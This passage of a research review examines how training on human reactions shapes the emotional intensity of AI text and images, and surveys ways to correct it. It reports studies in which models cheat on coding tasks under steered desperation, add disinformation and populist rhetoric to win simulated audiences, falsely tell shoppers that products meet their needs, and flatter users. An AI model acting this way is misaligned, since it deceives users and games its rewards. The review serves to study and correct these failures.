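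This is evidence against the idea that feedback always pushes models toward greater intensity, and it fits Berlyne's inverted U. The form of feedback may also matter. A user who writes that a reply is melodramatic tells the developer what to change, while a thumbs-down on the same reply could have been given for almost any reason.

A chatbot's manner can change a lot between releases. Findeis and colleagues found that ChatGPT's personality was less stable across versions than Claude's or Gemini's. The three model families had converged on similar levels of some traits, such as complimenting the user.

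### A calmer Claude

Post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, appears to have lowered arousal in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared the model before and after this stage. They examined its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than scoring its replies.

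To find patterns that correspond to emotions, the researchers chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, conveying the emotion without naming it. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave each emotion a vector, a list of numbers representing a direction in the model's internal activity.

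These vectors formed a rough version of Russell's circle. Their two main dimensions correlated with human ratings of pleasure at .81 and of arousal at .66. The vectors also responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, activity for "terrified" was higher for a dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the same prompts to the model before and after post-training. At the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model begins its reply, they measured how closely its activations matched each emotion's vector. In a separate check on eight prompts, measurements at this point correlated at .87 with those taken during the reply.

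After post-training, activity rose for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad states and fell for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate ones. The researchers describe this as a shift toward "lower valence and lower arousal". Exuberance, which is pleasant, and spite, which is unpleasant, both fell, and a simple move from positive to negative emotions would not explain that. Both are usually high in arousal, so the result is more informative about arousal than Meta's measure of positive tone is.

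The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, such as messages from an isolated user or questions about Claude being shut down. For each emotion, the researchers calculated how much post-training changed its activity on each kind of prompt. The two sets of changes correlated at .90 across emotions, so an emotion that became more active on neutral questions usually became more active on difficult ones too. The changes were somewhat larger on the difficult questions. Post-training seems to have altered Claude's general manner as well as its response to distress.

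That correlation may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. They took every measurement at the same point in the text, so any constant change in the model's activations there would appear in both sets of prompts and make them agree, even if part of the change had little to do with emotion. They also used the same vectors before and after post-training, assuming that each vector kept its meaning.

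The published replies fit the emotional interpretation. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the earlier model said it was flattered, while the finished one said such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". But these are a few selected examples, and a model's visible tone can differ from its internal activity. In another experiment, researchers artificially increased activity for desperation, and Claude cheated more on programming tasks without sounding desperate.

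The result shows that post-training doesn't have to make a model more excitable, but not that training on people's reactions makes one calmer. Post-training also includes other influences, such as example answers and rewards for completing tasks or behaving safely. People's reactions might have made Claude more enthusiastic while these other influences had a stronger calming effect. Separating the effects would take a comparison like Meta's, between versions of Claude that differed only in the weight given to human reactions.

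## Posts, headlines and images optimised for an audience

Meta and OpenAI combined their rewards for user reactions with rewards for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. Models that write headlines or advertisements may be trained only to get clicks, so any drift toward emotional intensity should be easier to see. Because people click before they read the article, a headline can also get clicks by promising more than the article delivers.

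### Headlines trained on clicks

*From What Works to Why It Works* found that ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on click data from randomised headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more hyperbolic and used a narrower vocabulary. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* attributes the work to a team led by Tong Wang and K. Sudhir at Yale, and says the tested headlines came from Upworthy, the website whose tests Robertson and colleagues analysed.

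The odds that a headline contained "shocking" rose about 110-fold, but a modest preference for the word could have caused this. Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a reward gap of 0.47 is enough to produce that increase if β, the weight of the penalty, is 0.1 (an assumed value). With that gap, headlines containing the word win about 62% of comparisons with otherwise equal headlines.

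The study counted words and did not measure arousal, though "shocking" suggests high arousal. Robertson and colleagues had found no increase in clicks from words expressing anger or fear. "Shocking" may attract clicks mainly by making people curious. Tests of individual headlines can't show how readers would react once nearly half of all headlines used the same word.

The researchers limited the drift by giving the model possible explanations of why some headlines beat others. A second language model proposed these after reading small batches of winning and losing headlines, for example that the winners left a gap in the reader's knowledge or focused on a protagonist. The researchers checked whether each explanation improved the generated headlines, searched for the best combination, and supplied it to the model during fine-tuning. Human evaluators preferred the new headlines 38% of the time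 and those from ordinary fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. Clickbait and hyperbole fell, although the method did not target them. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the study's measures at once.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering a model while it writes. One guide model favours features that make headlines engaging, and another penalises clickbait, which the paper treats as an excess of those features. Together, the guides resemble a reward that rises as the features intensify, up to a peak, and then falls.

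### Predicting what people click

Language models are poor at guessing what readers will click unless they have learned from actual clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines, each pair written for the same article. An 8-billion-parameter model picked the more-clicked headline 53.7% of the time when asked which it would click, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% when asked which had the higher click rate. After training on click records, the smaller model reached 86.5%. These pairs had the clearest differences in clicks, so accuracy on typical pairs would probably be lower.

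Before this training, the small model favoured headlines with question marks, although these tended to get fewer clicks. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for a punchier version about Batman that ended in "What gives?" Jung and An chose that pair to illustrate the error, so it doesn't show that calm headlines usually get more clicks. They examined seven features of headlines, including emphasis and digits, but not emotion.

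How well text predicts a reaction also depends on the reaction. A model trained on likes for short videos used titles and frame descriptions to predict whether a new video had a high or low rate of likes. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for an untrained model. For watch time, a model trained on captions was right only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Watch time would therefore be very noisy feedback for training a model to write captions.

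### Advertisements on Facebook

Noisy feedback can still be useful. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The researchers collected past advertisements that differed only in wording and trained a reward model to predict which version had the higher click rate. The reward model was right only about 57% of the time. They then trained a small Llama 2 model to write text that the reward model scored highly, with KL and length penalties.

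In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% (95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their text.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure emotional tone, so the extra clicks could have come from excitement, clearer offers or something else. They saw over-optimisation after a certain point in training, when the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before the decline, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. Advertisers were another check, since Meta showed the public only the text that advertisers selected.

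### Simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harms that might accompany success with an audience. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

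El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the simulated people chose. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict these people's comments. Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for five harms. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Messages | Win rate over the untrained model | Harm | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
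|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen 50.5%, Llama 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen 53.0%, Llama 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign statements | as above | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| News posts | Qwen 57.5%, Llama 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| News posts | as above | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

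Most of the harms increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the largest relative increase, 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's news posts, is a rise of about three percentage points, and disinformation in Llama's posts fell. The abstract's election figures don't describe a single model, because they combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

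El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populist rhetoric rose again, by 14–25% in relative terms for both models and both training methods. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose on average, though it varied more from run to run. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

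Populism was the most consistent result, and it is also the harm closest to arousal because it gives readers an enemy to be angry at. In one example, the untrained model's output described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the trained versions added "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But El and Zou acknowledge that populist rhetoric can also reflect real grievances, and they did not measure how emotional the statements were.

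Their other measures can miss arousal entirely. One trained model wrote that a "devastating blast" in the Pakistani city of Quetta had left "at least 78 people dead and 180 injured!" This did not count as disinformation because the figures were correct. Another version, which gave the number of dead as 80, did count, though the change hardly affects how upsetting the news is.

Simulated people may also have different tastes from real ones, as the small model's preference for question marks suggests. El and Zou checked this only for product descriptions. Real people chose between descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. El and Zou did not test whether real voters or social media users would reward the inflammatory statements and false posts.

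### How preferences shape images

Developers also use reward models trained on people's choices between pictures to steer many image generators. Some fine-tune the generator to produce pictures that the reward model scores highly. Others leave the generator unchanged and adjust the random noise it starts each picture from, keeping the changes that raise the score.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether attractive faces distort these judgements. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, described as AI-generated, and later to rate how attractive each face was. Two of the four were photographs of real people. When the researchers compared only the photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was stronger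 when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Good lighting can flatter a face as well as improve a photograph, so the test may not fully separate attractiveness from quality.

Reward models have a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 faces and altered 40 attributes one at a time, such as age, face shape and attractiveness. In four of the five preference-trained reward models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, at between .49 and .68. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was .30. Its raters had been told to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the prompt. People rating images for Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train one of the other four models, were instead asked to click the image they personally preferred.

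This bias can override what a user asks for. The researchers gave an image generator called PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise a reward model's score. An automated measure of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward model was meant to favour pictures that matched the prompt, but its score rose as the pictures stopped matching it. Subtracting an amount based on predicted attractiveness from reward scores removed most of their correlation with attractiveness, which fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for one reward model on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

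In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated faces from each of 23 image generators as more attractive than faces in photographs, though the prompts did not mention appearance. The generators could have learned this from flattering pictures, so the result alone doesn't show that preference training was responsible.

### Bleak pictures and angry faces

An attractive face may be pleasant, arousing or both, so unpleasant pictures are a better test. Frightening and angry pictures should do well if the preference is for arousal, and poorly if it is for pleasantness.

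In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) generated a picture expressing happiness and edited it to express anger, fear or sadness, trying to keep everything else the same. They then gave reward models a prompt that described the negative emotion. The table shows how often each model scored the matching picture higher than the happy one. BLIP, which matches pictures to text, had no preference training.

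| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

All three preference-trained models did worse than BLIP on every emotion, and HPSv3 usually chose the happy picture even when the prompt called for another emotion. This points to a preference for pleasantness. The comparison between anger and sadness is better evidence about arousal. BLIP recognised the two equally well, so anger wasn't harder to identify, but the preference-trained models chose the angry picture much less often than the sad one. If they favoured arousal, they should have chosen the angry picture more often. An angry face may also be more unpleasant to look at than a sad one, which would explain the difference without a bias against arousal.

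Generators trained on such rewards change in the same direction. Guo and colleagues compared Flux Dev with DanceFlux, a version trained further to score higher on an HPS reward model and match its prompts. They used 30 prompts for each emotion and used BLIP to score how well the faces expressed it, from 0 to 1. The score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61, while the scores for anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.51 to 0.27, 0.50 to 0.33 and 0.48 to 0.36 respectively. A user who wants a frightened face for a horror poster would probably not approve of a cheerful one on reflection, even if many raters liked cheerful faces in general.

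Reward models also favour polish. Guo and colleagues collected photographs with deliberate blur, grain or strange exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. The reward model HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts asked for the unusual effects. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures can reach 10 to 15.

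Some of this bias comes from how developers select the data. HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where annotators strongly agreed. This removed many of the disagreements that would have reflected unusual tastes. Flux Krea's developers instead trained it on their own team's tastes. It followed requests for unconventional pictures better than the other Flux models tested, though it also started from a less heavily trained version.

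### Saturated colours

Images could still become more arousing through their colours. In 1994 the psychologists Patricia Valdez and Albert Mehrabian reported that people found more saturated colours more arousing, while brighter colours were mainly more pleasant. So if a generator's images became more saturated but not brighter, that would be better evidence of a preference for arousal than if they became both.

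In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), generators that fill in missing parts of pictures developed different styles depending on the reward model used to train them. One generator, BrushNet, produced excessively bright pictures with unnaturally vivid colours when trained with the reward model HPSv2. Another reward model, PickScore, gave higher scores to dim lighting and muted colours. The results also depended on the generator, since HPSv2 gave pleasing results with one whose pictures were originally plain. Combining several reward models produced more balanced pictures, probably because their biases partly cancelled out.

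## Separating arousal from approval in reward data

Combining reward models cancels a bias only if the models don't all share it. Reward models trained on people's choices may well all be biased toward emotionally intense outputs, because they learn from the same kind of data. To correct for this, a developer needs to know how much of the preference for intensity people would stand by on reflection, and the choices alone don't show that.

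### One label, two causes

A preference pair records which answer a person chose, whatever the reason. Suppose an answer one unit more arousing than its rival wins 52.5% of the time. In the additive reward r = w·q + λ·a, where q is the quality of the content and a is arousal, this could mean that λ = 0.1 and raters like intensity for itself. It could also mean that λ = 0 and the livelier answers happen to be slightly better. A regression of choices on arousal alone estimates approximately

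λ + w·c/σa²

where c is the covariance of quality and arousal. If w and σa are both 1, then λ = 0.1 with c = 0 gives 0.1, and so does λ = 0 with c = 0.1. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different causes produce the same data. More votes would only pin down the 0.1 more precisely.

Knowing λ would still not be enough to correct the reward, because intensity sometimes makes an answer better. Suppose considered approval is w·q + μ·a, where μ is the credit people would give to intensity on reflection. This credit may be positive for a runner who needs encouragement and negative for someone who has just lost a parent. The unwanted part of the preference is λ − μ, so a penalty should cancel λ completely only if μ is zero. An experiment that changes only the tone can measure λ, but measuring μ requires evidence of what people think later or with better information.

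### What a blanket correction removes

The four answers about the ten-kilometre race show what goes wrong when a developer removes everything that correlates with arousal. Suppose nervous runners have good reason to like the two pleasant answers and don't care about intensity. In the feedback log, as in much real writing, most of the intense answers are pleasant and most of the calm ones are not. The numbers below are invented.

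| Answer | Number in the log | Liking | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and intense | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pleasant and calm | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Unpleasant and intense | 10 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Unpleasant and calm | 40 | 0 | 0.0 |

Intense answers have an average liking of 0.8 and calm ones 0.2. A developer who wants the two averages to match could subtract 0.6 from the score of every intense answer. The lively encouragement would then score 0.6 less than the calm encouragement, though runners liked them equally, because the subtraction would also remove credit for being encouraging.

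A regression that included both pleasantness and intensity would correctly attribute the whole effect to pleasantness. But the developer would have to think of including pleasantness and then measure it. The same problem arises with the soundness of advice, which is harder to measure.

### Arousal as a covariate

The easiest correction is to add arousal to the regression that predicts people's choices, as LMArena did with its tone labels. The developer supplies the choices, an arousal score for each answer, and scores for anything else that might explain the choices, such as length. The regression returns a weight for arousal, and the developer can subtract that weight times an answer's arousal score from the answer's reward.

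That weight can be badly wrong if the regression measures quality poorly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows this in a simulation of answer length. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers better and longer, while length has no effect on ratings. The reward model is trained on only a noisy measure of quality, so it attributes some of quality's effect to length, and a policy could then raise its score by padding its answers.

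Controlling for a noisy measure of quality only partly corrects the weight a regression gives to arousal. Suppose raters care only about quality, so that on a scale where quality's true weight is 1, arousal's is zero. Suppose also that quality and arousal correlate at 0.3, and that half the variation in the quality measure is noise. A regression without the quality measure gives arousal a weight of 0.30, and adding the measure lowers it only to 0.16.

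The simulation corrects for length by removing whatever length can predict from both the ratings and the quality measure, then relating what remains. This correctly gives length a weight near zero, but the simulation made length irrelevant by design. With real ratings, a developer doesn't know in advance that arousal should get no weight.

Errors in the arousal score have the opposite effect, leaving some of the preference for arousing outputs in place. In *VIBE*, two automated scorers' arousal ratings of the same outputs correlated at only .42. If both scorers are equally noisy, a regression using one of them would estimate arousal's weight at less than half its true value.

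### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Matched rewrites can be used to estimate the effect of tone without measuring quality. A language model rewrites an answer to be calmer or more intense while keeping the content the same, and a reward model or a group of people scores both versions. The estimate is the average difference between the scores.

The difficulty is that language models change more than they are told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these accidental changes by rewriting twice. To measure how a reward model responds to intensity in an answer that was intense to begin with, a researcher would compare

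score of (calm version, rewritten to be intense) − score of (calm version)

Both of these texts come from the rewriter, so both should contain its usual accidental changes.

In one test, Reber and colleagues measured how starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, affected a film review's score. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. A rewriter changed the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When the rewriter restored the opening "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.

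Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Simple comparisons of answers with and without a feature had exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, but understated the effect of positive sentiment. This result concerns valence rather than arousal, but it suggests that reward models can favour a tone more strongly than ordinary data shows. Another reward model was meant to remove several biases, including the preference for length. It had improved less on length than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity.

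The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, but it relies on two assumptions that may not hold for arousal. One is that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that corrects typos does so in both directions, but it may drop a warning when making the text more exciting and not restore it when making the text calmer. The other is that accidental changes have the same effect on the score whatever the tone. People would need to check that the advice and its warnings are still there after rewriting.

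Making a calm answer more intense and making an intense one calmer may also have effects of different sizes, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. If liking follows Berlyne's inverted U, adding intensity would improve a flat answer and removing some would improve an overexcited one. Averaging the two effects could then make raters appear indifferent to tone. Even a perfect set of rewrites would measure only λ, the preference people have when they rate, and not how much of that preference they would endorse.

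### Reward models that ignore a feature

Developers can also train a reward model to ignore a feature. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start with preference pairs and a label for the unwanted feature, such as length. They group the answers by that feature and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups. They compare the groups either across all answers (the unconditional version) or separately within the answers people chose and within those they rejected (the conditional version).

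To test this, Wang and colleagues planted the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right" in training data for factual questions. It appeared in the better answer 80% of the time and in the worse answer the other 20%. They trained a policy with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic on 92.67% of the questions. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional version to 19.78%.

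The correction can make a model less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers skewed collections of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as food, and then trained models to judge whether reviews were positive. On film reviews from IMDB, the conditional version reduced the models' reliance on the concept, but their average accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, the same method raised accuracy to at least 97%, so a developer would have to measure the side effects in each case.

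The unconditional version would also take away deserved credit in the example of the four answers about the race. It would penalise a reward model that scored answers only on pleasantness, because intense answers would get high scores more often than calm ones. The conditional version compares liked answers only with other liked answers, so the two pleasant ones could keep equal scores. But it depends on the raters having chosen correctly. If excitement helped some answers win, the calm winners had to be better in other ways to win without it. Giving calm and intense winners equal scores would then still reward the intense ones partly for being exciting.

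Developers can't always name the irrelevant features in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training discourages the other part from containing anything that predicts people's choices, so that it collects irrelevant features such as style.

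Yang and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, then tested the reward models on data where the phrase appeared at random. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on clean data, while theirs was 1.7 points lower. An AI judge preferred dialogue from policies trained with their reward model to the ordinary policy's in 54.8% of comparisons, with 33.1% ties.

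It is less clear that the method would discard arousal. The planted phrase predicted the training choices well, and the training objective does not mark such a feature as irrelevant. If raters choose exciting answers, excitement also predicts their choices, and the objective pushes predictive features into the part that determines the reward.

Planted phrases are also an easier case than tone. The researchers added them to existing preference pairs, so they knew the phrases deserved no credit. But raters see an answer's tone when they choose, and some of their response to it may be justified.

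In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as a weighted sum of features that a language model has described in words, such as "ethical considerations". Developers can decide how much each feature counts by editing its weight. When the researchers changed the weights of some safety features, scores shifted on the relevant data with little effect elsewhere. They did not test arousal, which would be harder to edit if it is spread over many features. Lowering the weight of a feature for excitement would also reduce the credit for excitement on every prompt, including those where people want it.

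Another option is to keep the preference from growing rather than remove it. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) address training in rounds, where a model learns from newly labelled examples of its own answers and can accumulate biases. They used a language model to infer which features had decided each choice in the original human data. Tone was one of five kinds of feature. In later rounds, they instructed the model to write with those features in their original proportions.

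This reduced the drift and also limited the growth in length, which the method hadn't targeted. But if the original raters overvalued excitement, the method would preserve their mistake.

### Rating tone and substance separately

A developer could also ask people to rate separately how sound the advice is and how much they like the tone, then train a reward model on each set of ratings and choose how much each model counts. "ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" describes a related automated method, which splits a reward model's score into one part for quality and one for length. Developers then train the policy only on the quality part.

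People can sometimes separate such judgements. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found the friendlier chatbots more engaging but no more helpful. But in Mannering and colleagues' experiment, participants ranked attractive faces higher even when told to judge only image quality. An answer in an excited tone could likewise get a higher mark for soundness than it deserves, especially from a rater who can't check the facts. Even with two ratings, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give tone.

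Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. This requires no new ratings, only the two existing scores and a threshold, and it prevents warmth from making up for a bad answer.

The helpfulness threshold limits the damage but doesn't separate arousal from approval. If two replies both pass, the one that wins more hearts can still score higher even if it is slightly less helpful. As a model improves and nearly all its replies pass, the threshold stops making a difference. It also fails if the helpfulness score itself favours lively replies.

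### Ratings after the consequences

All these corrections apply to ratings people give straight after reading. A developer can instead ask for ratings later, once people know what happened. Later ratings measure considered approval, and so μ, more closely than any adjustment to immediate ratings.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method called hindsight simulation on this idea. In its main experiments, a chatbot advises a customer who has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. A rating given at the end of the conversation depends on what the customer expects from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating.

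Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer bad outcomes would raise ethical problems. Liang and colleagues therefore had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, play the customer, decide what to buy, simulate the outcome and then compare two conversations. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making a false promise. The researchers then trained a smaller model on 10,000 of these comparisons.

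In simulation, training a chatbot on immediate feedback raised customer satisfaction while the real value of its advice fell. The chatbot learned to claim falsely that products met the customer's requirement. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on feedback given in hindsight truthfully said that none of the televisions had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, randomly assigning them to one chatbot or the other in ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. True utility was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one.

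| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. Once people knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with how well those people had done.

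The study is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it isn't evidence about arousal. The harm came from false claims, and the study didn't measure arousal. AI models produced all the training labels. The participants also learned the outcome straight away, so the study tested the effect of knowing the consequences, not the effect of emotions fading.

Rating answers again in hindsight would correct for excitement only where the excitement had consequences. An excited answer that persuades someone to buy the wrong television would lose some of its rating, while one that gets a nervous runner to the starting line would rightly keep it. An excited explanation of why the sky is blue has no later outcome to judge, so the second rating may just repeat the first.

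Asking people to rate an output a week later would give their excitement time to fade. But if people who had enjoyed the output were more likely to reply, the delayed ratings would have the same selection bias as heart reactions.

### Valence and arousal inside a language model

Many of these corrections need a reliable way to measure or change arousal, and looking inside the model may provide one. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched the internal activity of three open models for directions that correspond to valence and arousal.

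The researchers took 211,225 short texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and calculated how the model's average activity for each emotion differed from its activity for neutral text. They then had the model itself rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, and looked for the two directions that best reproduced those ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the ratings was .97 for the valence direction and .87 for the arousal direction. The emotions formed a rough circle like Russell's.

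The high correlations come from the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used to find the directions, so they partly reflect how the directions were fitted to those emotions. A harder test was to place 44,728 single words along the two directions and compare the results with human ratings from Mohammad's lexicon. The correlation was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. The directions therefore account for about half the variation in how pleasant people find words, but only about 5% of the variation in how arousing they find them, so the arousal direction is not yet a good tool for scoring text. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which a single word lacks.

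It works better for changing text. Sun and colleagues steered the model by adding each direction to its activity as it answered 130 neutral prompts. A regression model then scored the answers for valence and arousal from 1 to 5. The table shows how the scores changed under the strongest steering they report.

| Direction of the push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
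| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | negligible | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | negligible | −0.16 |

Raising arousal barely changed valence, but moving valence in either direction raised arousal. Making the answers more pleasant raised arousal almost as much as targeting arousal directly. Warriner and colleagues found the same V-shaped pattern in words. Rewards that seem to concern only positive tone may therefore raise arousal too. Positivity rose in Meta's experiment with hearts, and if its chatbot behaved like Llama did here, arousal probably rose as well.

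However, no humans rated the steered answers. The regressor learned from human ratings of text in which strong valence and arousal tend to go together, so it may have given higher arousal scores to answers that were only more pleasant.

### Training toward a chosen tone

A developer who can set arousal directly doesn't need to let people's reactions decide it. Kim (2026), in *VA-DPO*, trains a model to write at any chosen point on Russell's two axes. Each prompt comes with a target, such as valence 0.5 and arousal −0.3, for something pleasant and fairly calm. The model writes several candidate texts, and a regressor measures how far each one is from the target:

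distance = √((valence − target valence)² + (arousal − target arousal)²)

A candidate at (0.4, −0.1) is 0.22 away from that target, and one at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.71 away. Both are about equally pleasant, but the first is preferred because it is calmer and therefore closer to the target. Kim forms a preference pair only when the two distances differ by more than 0.2, because smaller differences may be measurement error. The model then learns from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

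For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance from the target was 33% smaller than when Kim only stated the target in the prompt. The correlation between requested and measured values rose from .80 to .93 for valence and from .46 to .75 for arousal. A second regressor not used in training also ranked the method first, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of one scorer. Scores on a general knowledge test did not change.

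The writing got somewhat worse. An AI judge's scores out of 5 fell from 4.36 to 4.08 for fluency, from 3.52 to 3.16 for naturalness and from 3.68 to 3.11 for relevance. Arousal was again the weaker axis, with the regressor's agreement with human ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.79 for valence. A model can therefore hit the regressor's target and still sound too excited to a reader.

VA-DPO controls arousal, but it doesn't determine how much arousal people would approve of. Someone still has to choose the targets, and the right one differs between a birthday message and a question about a bereavement. At least that choice is explicit and developers can test it, whereas training on hearts sets the level of arousal without anyone noticing.

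### Why a calmer model may still flatter

Changing arousal can change more than tone. Sun and colleagues also steered their models on multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it matched the user's opinion. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Test | Less aroused | Unsteered | More aroused |
|---|---|---|---|
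| Political opinions | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Philosophical opinions | 65% | 69% | 71% |

On a third test, about language research, lowering arousal reduced sycophancy from 97% to 84%. Steering in random directions made almost no difference, so the changes don't seem to come from disruption alone. Steering also affected how often the models refused requests, so a developer who adjusts tone this way should repeat the model's safety tests.

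Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward calm made it more sycophantic, although the results above suggest that a calmer model would flatter less. They steered the model with vectors for particular emotions in conversations where users pressed it to agree. Steering toward happy or loving also increased sycophancy. Steering away from these three emotions reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher. Steering toward desperate, angry or afraid also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

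One user told Claude that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested that the matches were coincidences. When the researchers steered it toward loving, it called the paintings "a profound gift". When they steered it away from calm, its reply was intense but not sycophantic. It swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

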